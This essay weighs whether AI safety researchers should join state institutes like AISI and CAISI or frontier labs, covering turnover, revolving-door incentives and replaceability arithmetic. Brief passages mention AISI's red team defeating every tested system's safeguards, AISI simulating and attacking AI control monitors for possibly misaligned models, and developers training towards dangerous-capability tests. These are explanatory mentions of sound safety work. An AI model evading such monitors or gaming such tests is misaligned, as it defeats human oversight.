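Two of AISI's most prominent recruits from the labs stopped working there full-time in 2026. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced that he was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons. He called AISI his favourite job so far and wrote that his reasons for joining still held. People rarely criticise colleagues in a farewell post, especially if they may work with them again, but Irving is starting a non-profit rather than returning to a lab, which fits what he wrote.

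Leung gave up her full-time posts at AISI and Downing Street at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. She remains AISI's vice-chair and advises the government's AI taskforce, so the institute keeps some of her knowledge and contacts. In October, AISI was also inviting expressions of interest in a research director post. Summerfield holds that title, but AISI may want a second research director.

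Several less senior staff have moved to non-profits. Wallich went to the Constellation Institute, an American organisation that supports AI safety researchers. Tom Reed, who worked mostly on pre-release testing, went to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of AISI's founders, left the civil service in August 2024, less than a year after the institute opened.

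These cases probably make the move to non-profits look more common than it is. People who host podcasts or run public programmes mention their former employers, whereas an engineer who leaves AISI for a lab may only update an online profile. Korbak is one researcher known to have moved from AISI to a lab. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading models' written reasoning, lists AISI as his employer, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI had dismissed him, among others.

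### The missing turnover figures

Neither government appears to have published how many people leave its institute each year or where they go. Britain's civil service statistics are mostly broken down by department, so they don't show a unit of AISI's size separately. No one is known to have surveyed lab researchers on whether they have considered a state institute, or institute staff on whether they have had offers from labs.

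AISI's growth doesn't show how many of its staff leave. A body with 100 technical staff that hires 40 people a year and loses 20 grows at the same rate as one that hires 25 and loses 5. But a new recruit would see a fifth of her colleagues leave every year at the first, compared with a twentieth at the second, and those who left would often take knowledge that nobody had written down.

MPs have noticed the risk. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of the November 2026 committee report describes AISI's work as dependent on its ability to get talented staff. An MP could ask the government in a written question how many technical staff joined and left AISI in each year since 2023. Until then, a candidate can ask how many of the people who were on her prospective team two years ago are still there.

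### Why lab researchers left in 2026

Discontent at the labs should help the institutes recruit, and there was plenty of it in 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over the danger that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so leaving cost him money. It is unclear where he went next.

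Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained her reasons in the New York Times.

Other researchers changed labs. Andrea Vallone had led OpenAI's work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. In January she joined Anthropic's alignment team under Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024, as The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI a few weeks later.

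None of these five is known to have joined a state institute. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, and public resignations are unusual, but researchers who resign in public may have a reason to avoid the civil service. Coxon wanted to warn people about AI companies, and civil servants have to be politically impartial and need permission to speak to the press about their work. AISI probably appeals more to researchers who want to persuade officials than to those who have just quit a job to speak freely.

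Researchers who leave a lab but still want to do technical research often find it easiest to join another lab, which offers similar work and pay and already understands what their old job involved. The institutes have to recruit from the smaller group of people who have lost confidence in labs generally or never wanted to work at one.

### The argument over the revolving door

People who move between a public body and the companies it examines may make the public body better at its job. A researcher who has written a lab's safety case knows which tests the lab tends to leave out. She can tell whether an engineer's excuse is reasonable, and her former colleagues may answer her questions more frankly because they know her. This matters particularly at AISI, which can't order a lab to explain anything. Her knowledge becomes less useful as labs change their methods, and confidentiality agreements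 may stop her from using some of it.

The other view is that an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI in two years has a reason not to annoy OpenAI now. Even if she isn't corrupt, she might choose a milder adjective in a report, or accept an explanation she would have questioned from a company she would never work for.

Research on other public bodies supports both views. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, had generally been more aggressive in enforcement if they later joined firms that defend companies against the commission. A likely explanation is that tough enforcement lets lawyers show future employers their skill.

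AISI's work includes both kinds of incentive. Labs hire people to find faults in their models, so a red-teamer who breaks a model in six hours shows every lab her skill, and hoping for a lab job should make her try harder. The red team has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, which would be surprising if its testers were going easy on the companies.

Like a patent examiner, an AISI researcher who reviews a lab's safety case has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Outsiders rarely see the case or her comments, so a lenient review would be hard to detect. Leniency in deciding what to leave out of a public report would also be hard to detect. There is no public evidence that AISI staff have softened such judgements, but there would probably be none even if they had.

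Kelly's move to Anthropic shows why individual cases are hard to judge. The American institute signed its agreement with Anthropic while she was director, and she joined the company the following year. Nothing suggests that she favoured Anthropic, and the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI at the same time. But someone who already distrusts the institutes will find the sequence suspicious, and no published rule or record can show that they are wrong.

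Korbak's case suggests a different problem. If OpenAI dismissed him over his dealings with outside evaluators, which it disputes, former institute staff can't necessarily make a lab more open from within, and being trusted by both sides can get them fired.

Labs may also worry about AISI staff leaving for a competitor. AISI's Model Transparency team sees written reasoning that each company would want to keep from its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic might share less with AISI if a member of that team left for Google DeepMind, even if she never disclosed anything.

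A long ban on taking lab jobs after leaving AISI would reduce both worries but make recruitment harder. Some AISI staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave, and a researcher is more likely to accept £90,000 a year if she can return to a lab afterwards. AISI could pay people to wait before joining a lab. Six months' salary for a level 4 researcher would be about £45,000. AISI could afford this for a few people a year, but it would use money that could otherwise pay for new staff.

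Recusal is less burdensome. An evaluator stops working on a company's models once she starts talking to it about a job, as American federal rules already require. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so an evaluator applying to three of them would have almost nothing left to test.

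## What one researcher adds in each place

The last premise in the case for an institute is that a researcher adds more there than she would at a lab. To test it, she has to ask what would happen at each place without her. An institute with good access, attentive ministers and a secure budget could still be the wrong employer for her, because someone just as good might have taken the post.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, illustrates replaceability with a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, a slightly less efficient worker would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. By the same reasoning, an AI safety researcher could have an impressive career and make almost no difference.

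80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, popularised this argument and later qualified it. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and that the top candidate may be much better than the runner-up. Benjamin Todd, who wrote it, apologised to readers whom the simpler version had discouraged from taking useful jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer has a 70 percent chance of filling the post without the researcher, and that the substitute would do 60 percent as much. Then, on average, 42 percent of her work would have happened anyway, and she adds the other 58 percent.

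Todd also notes that the runner-up is free to do useful work elsewhere, so if she takes the lab post, the lab's second choice may go to AISI. As long as both employers fill all their posts, her choice mainly changes who works where, and she should go where her lead over the other candidates is largest. If one of them can't fill its posts, she adds a whole researcher by going there.

### A sum for comparing two posts

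The value of a post to the world can be written as a sum:

(yearly contribution − what the likely replacement would have done) × years the post stays useful + effect on later work − harm from speeding up frontier models

The effect on later work is the difference the post makes to what a researcher can do after leaving, through skills, contacts or reputation. It can be negative if the job distorts her judgement. The harm is how much more she speeds up the frontier than her replacement would.

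The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical researcher who plans to stay five years. All the numbers are invented, and the units have no meaning outside the example. The useful years are calculated from a 20 percent chance each year that a reversal makes the institute post no longer useful, and a 5 percent chance for the lab post.

| | Institute | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly contribution | 10 | 14 |
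| Replacement's yearly contribution | 5 | 11 |
| Difference per year | 5 | 3 |
| Useful years out of five | 3.36 | 4.52 |
| Difference over the whole post | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| Effect on later work | +3 | +6 |
| Harm from speeding up frontier models | −0.5 | −3 |
| Total | 19.3 | 16.6 |

The institute has the higher total here, although the researcher does more impressive work at the lab. But if the lab's second choice would have contributed 10 units a year instead of 11, the lab's total would rise to 21.1 and exceed the institute's. Even a hiring committee might struggle to tell a 10-unit candidate from an 11-unit one. The calculation therefore can't settle a close case, but a researcher can use it to find out which of her guesses determines the answer.

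### What a reversal costs

With a 20 percent yearly chance of reversal, the post is useful in the first year and has an 80 percent chance of still being useful in the second, 64 percent in the third, 51 percent in the fourth and 41 percent in the fifth. That adds up to about 3.36 expected useful years over the five, compared with about 4.52 if the yearly chance is 5 percent. The riskier post therefore has to be worth about 35 percent more a year to match the safer one, before counting later work and harm.

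How much better the riskier post must be depends heavily on how long the researcher plans to stay. Over two years, she could expect 1.8 useful years in the riskier post and 1.95 in the safer one, so the riskier post needs to be only about 8 percent better. Over ten years, it needs to be about 80 percent better. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, worked there for about two years, and political risk should rarely decide the choice for a stay of that length.

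The calculation also assumes that a post is worth nothing once it is reversed, which is too pessimistic because a researcher whose team closes can take her skills to another employer. The next table assumes that she contributes some share of what she was adding before for the rest of the five years.

| Share she keeps after a reversal | Useful years at 20% risk | Useful years at 5% risk | Extra yearly value the riskier post needs |
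|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.36 | 4.52 | 35% |
| Half | 4.18 | 4.76 | 14% |
| Four fifths | 4.67 | 4.90 | 5% |
| All | 5 | 5 | None |

If she keeps half, the institute's lead in the invented example grows, from 19.3 against 16.6 to 23.4 against 17.3.

If an institute closes, how much of her value a researcher keeps depends on her work. Someone who can design tests for deception can do the same for a non-profit the following month, but someone who was valuable for knowing which official to call loses most of that value. Classified results have to stay behind. People do take general experience with them, and 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* offers Jade Leung's move from OpenAI to AISI as an example to lab employees.

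### The published arguments

Most people who have written about this choice had already made it or were recruiting for one side. Bilal Chughtai collected the arguments in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025) shortly before he joined a lab's safety team. He lists unreleased models, computing power, strong colleagues and good prospects afterwards as reasons to choose a lab. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) also rates labs among the best places to gain experience, but its recommendation is "it's complicated", and it lists CAISI and AISI first among the alternatives. 80,000 Hours last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, so the advice predates most of the incidents now relevant to the choice.

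Anthropic builds frontier models on a bet by its leaders that powerful AI is probably coming whatever one company does, so developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. If they are right, even staff who only help the company succeed are doing some good. The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, which 80,000 Hours attributes partly to Anthropic's example. But Anthropic can also lower the standard it set, as it did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

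Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and argues that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because he thinks the industry would be worse without it. But his decision doesn't depend on that, since a person can do good in a particular job at a company that is bad for the world. He is right to separate the two questions, because a researcher who thinks a lab is bad for the world still needs a further argument to show that her own work there would be harmful.

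Carlsmith also agreed with Anthropic on what he could publish before he started. He needs approval to write about his work there and can otherwise write what he likes, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. Other candidates could ask for the same terms.

A researcher can also do good by donating lab pay. MacAskill concluded that people in well-paid jobs who give away much of their income often do more good than charity workers, because nobody would have made the donations in their place. An Anthropic employee commenting under Carlsmith's post says the company matches gifts of shares, three to one on up to half of an early employee's equity and one to one on up to a quarter of a later employee's. That could fund a lot of research elsewhere. But the shares are worth more if the company does well, so even a safety researcher who means to give them all away has a reason to hope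 her findings don't delay a launch.

Joe Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), he advises against working at any frontier lab and suggests NIST or an AI safety institute among the alternatives. His best arguments are against joining a lab to sound the alarm from inside. Labs show their most sensitive information to senior staff first, so a new recruit probably won't see the decisive evidence. She can also blow the whistle only once, because managers will keep her away from sensitive work afterwards, and she may wait too long for proof that outsiders would understand. These arguments count against joining a lab solely to warn the public, but they have little bearing on the case for doing ordinary safety research there.

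Irving's testimony in favour of the institute carries weight because he has changed his mind about part of the question. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside a developer. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls this "a bad take". He now thinks only some research needs a lab, mainly work that requires reinforcement learning at full scale (training by trial and reward) or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. He is about to run an independent research organisation, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he has held senior posts at both kinds of employer.

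In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, a post recruiting for his own team at AISI, Bloom argues that an institute researcher is useful whether or not politicians become willing to act on AI, though he expects her to matter more if they do. Governments would then need people who know which rules would work. Otherwise, AISI can still make safe practices easier for labs to adopt and point out flaws in their safety arguments. His argument fits Britain better than the United States, where CAISI can no longer publish its assessments of models and has less chance to put pressure on a lab.

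The AI Security Institute described itself in a July 2026 advert as "the best place to shape both AI development and government action". Lab staff have more direct influence over their own models, as ministers' advisers do over policy. The claim to offer both is easier to defend, because few employers give a technical researcher a route to each. Irving had been at AISI only a few days when officials wanted his input on the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Other researchers could have checked the wording equally well, but he was there when the question came up.

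### Whether lab safety teams are crowded

Chughtai reports that far more people want to join lab safety teams than the teams can hire, and that the next-best candidate may or may not be much worse. But Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that only about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked on safety, or 3.4 percent, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Mentat adds that it is unclear what counted as safety work.

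These claims are compatible, because a team can be tiny relative to its company and still turn away excellent people. Olson's figure is a good reason for labs to create more safety posts, but an applicant for an existing post should care more about how many other strong candidates could fill it.

80,000 Hours takes the labs' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that they are short of talent. That is probably true of senior posts. OpenAI filled its head of preparedness job by hiring from Anthropic, leaving a gap there. The argument is less convincing for junior posts on popular topics. The blog post *Have we already lost?* claims that in 2026 Anthropic employs more than half of all AI safety talent, weighted by skill. This is one writer's estimate, and others might weigh skill differently, but Carlsmith also considers the concentration a real problem and accepts that he has added to it.

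Crowding reduces what each researcher adds more when everyone works on the same ideas. Irving thinks safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. Chughtai expects most recruits to speed up an existing research programme and few to start their own. According to 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, someone else in a crowded field would probably have done the same work soon afterwards. A lab recruit on a popular programme may therefore bring a result forward by a few months. A researcher with an unusual idea could produce something nobody else would have tried, if she can find an employer who lets her work on it.

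### Whether safety work speeds up the labs

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models behave as people intend, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. 80,000 Hours and Rogero both cite it, but 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, while Rogero thinks the great majority of safety work at labs enables or excuses building larger models. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that studying dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building new ones.

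Nobody seems to have measured the effect, so the size of the harm is a guess. It is easier to judge roughly which research topics do more harm. Work that makes models follow instructions more reliably directly helps companies sell products. A filter that blocks questions about anthrax doesn't make a model more capable, though it may let a company release a model it would otherwise have held back. Jacob Coxon said when he resigned that OpenAI and Anthropic care more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). If so, they are unlikely to use the time they save to be more cautious.

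People often discount the harm they do because another engineer would have done it, but count all the good as their own. If a replacement would have done half of each, both should be halved, and a job that does more harm than good still does.

MacAskill argues that an engineer at a petrochemical company, whose job would otherwise go to someone else, makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon with her than with her replacement. Todd replies that most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by their results forbid harming people even when someone else is about to do it. It would still be wrong to shoot someone a hitman was about to shoot. The top candidate for a lab job also can't assume she would do no more harm than the runner-up, since the lab chose her expecting her to be better at the job.

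Institute staff face this problem too. Rogero notes that developers can train models towards tests of dangerous abilities to improve their performance, and that includes any tests an institute publishes. But the harm is probably smaller than at a lab.

### How soon a method reaches deployment

Chughtai argues that research helps only if it eventually changes a system that people use. An outsider has to hope that someone at the lab reads her paper, believes it and changes what they are doing. Inside a lab, a manager is responsible for making the case for the research. He admits that managers don't always succeed, as the history of OpenAI's Superalignment team shows.

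Outside researchers can sometimes get faults fixed as quickly as lab staff can. OpenAI repaired the two flaws that CAISI found in its agent within one business day. Labs take longer to adopt new methods from outside, but they do adopt some. Redwood Research, a non-profit, pioneered AI control, the oversight of models that may be misaligned. When AISI began to study control, no developer had such defences, so AISI's researchers simulated them and then attacked them. By the spring of 2026, Irving writes, both OpenAI and Anthropic had deployed monitors that check their models' work after the fact. Nobody has shown how much AISI contributed to this, but the idea came from outside the labs and reached them within about two and a half years of Redwood's first paper on it.

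The delay matters more the sooner the danger arrives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab researcher's method reaches her own company's models after one year and spreads no further, while an institute researcher's method takes three years but is then adopted by three companies. Over five years, the lab method provides four company-years of protection and the institute method provides six. Over four years, each provides three. Over three years, the institute method arrives too late to protect anyone. A researcher who expects the critical period within two or three years has a strong reason to choose a lab. That reason is weaker if the lab publishes her method or if she is most worried about rival companies' models.

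### Whether government is short of technical staff

The main argument for a shortage is the institutes' lower pay, which 80,000 Hours also lists as a recruitment disadvantage. A lab can raise its offer until somebody accepts, while AISI has a published pay ceiling, so a post is more likely to stay empty when a good candidate turns AISI down. But there are no public figures on how many AISI posts stay empty or how many qualified people apply, and lower pay alone doesn't prove a shortage.

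CAISI is short of money. None of its teams were hiring at the end of September, so even an outstanding applicant couldn't add anything until a vacancy appeared. If Congress raised its budget, CAISI would suddenly need many specialists, and the first good applicants might be very hard to replace.

AISI seems to need senior researchers most. Irving used his farewell post to invite experienced research leaders to "come and do my job", and Bloom says that the more senior people at AISI are, the more likely it is that they could be working at a frontier lab. If a senior researcher joins, AISI might otherwise have gone without nearly all of the work she does there, because few people with her experience would accept the pay. This is much less clear for a new graduate, who may be competing with many others attracted by early responsibility and a central London office.

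### Four researchers

An interpretability researcher studies a model's internal workings to learn how it reaches its answers. If her question concerns the newest Claude or GPT model, the lab that built it has the advantage because it has access to the weights. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses interpretability methods, mostly on open-weight models. A reposted advert for its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Model Transparency* role mentions probes and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. Bloom reports that the team also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

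What she adds depends on who would be hired in her place as well as on access. Suppose her work is worth 1 unit a year at AISI and 2 at the lab, because the lab gives her access to its weights. If the next candidate would do half of her work at AISI and 80 percent of it at the lab, she adds 0.5 units at AISI and 0.4 at the lab. These numbers are also invented, and if the lab's next candidate would do only 70 percent, she would add more at the lab, 0.6 units. An unpopular method, which few other candidates would pursue, tips the choice towards AISI.

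An evaluation engineer builds the software that runs tests on AI agents and keeps the agents contained. Labs employ many engineers who could learn this work, so she may be easy to replace there. At the AI Security Institute (AISI), other organisations can use what she builds. For example, AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough. On 1 October 2026, AISI also described the changes it had made to secure its evaluations and the work that remained, so it clearly needs her skills. Open-source tools would also remain available after a policy reversal. AISI looks like the better choice for her, unless she wants to build monitors for the agents that labs use internally. That work requires a lab's logs, and a lab that is deploying agents quickly may need her more urgently.

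A biosecurity specialist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Few people have both this knowledge and experience with AI models, so any employer might struggle to replace her. At a lab, she could improve the safeguards on one company's models, but those safeguards would not cover another company's open-weight model. At an institute, she could compare many models and take her findings to officials responsible for public health or for rules on companies that make DNA to order.

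CAISI would suit an American specialist better than it suits most researchers because of its remit and its classified testing. The halt to publishing also matters less to her, since she would want to keep many of her results secret anyway. A British specialist has similar reasons to choose AISI. The main exception is when a frontier lab has nobody with her expertise, because there she might prevent a dangerous release before any institute sees the model.

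A researcher without American citizenship can't join CAISI. If she is new to Britain, AISI's clearance rules may reduce what she adds there in her first few years, but she might still add at least as much as she would at a lab's London office. An American lab could hire her if she gets a visa, but another export control like the one in June 2026 could cut her off from its newest models.

A reversal can also harm a foreign researcher more than a citizen. If losing her job means leaving the country and the field, she keeps none of her contribution, and the riskier post needs the full 35 percent premium over five years, compared with 14 percent for a colleague who can stay and keeps half. The calculation should therefore include visa terms. A British Skilled Worker visa ties her to a sponsoring employer and normally gives her about 60 days to find another if the job ends, while a Global Talent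 visa lets her change employers freely.
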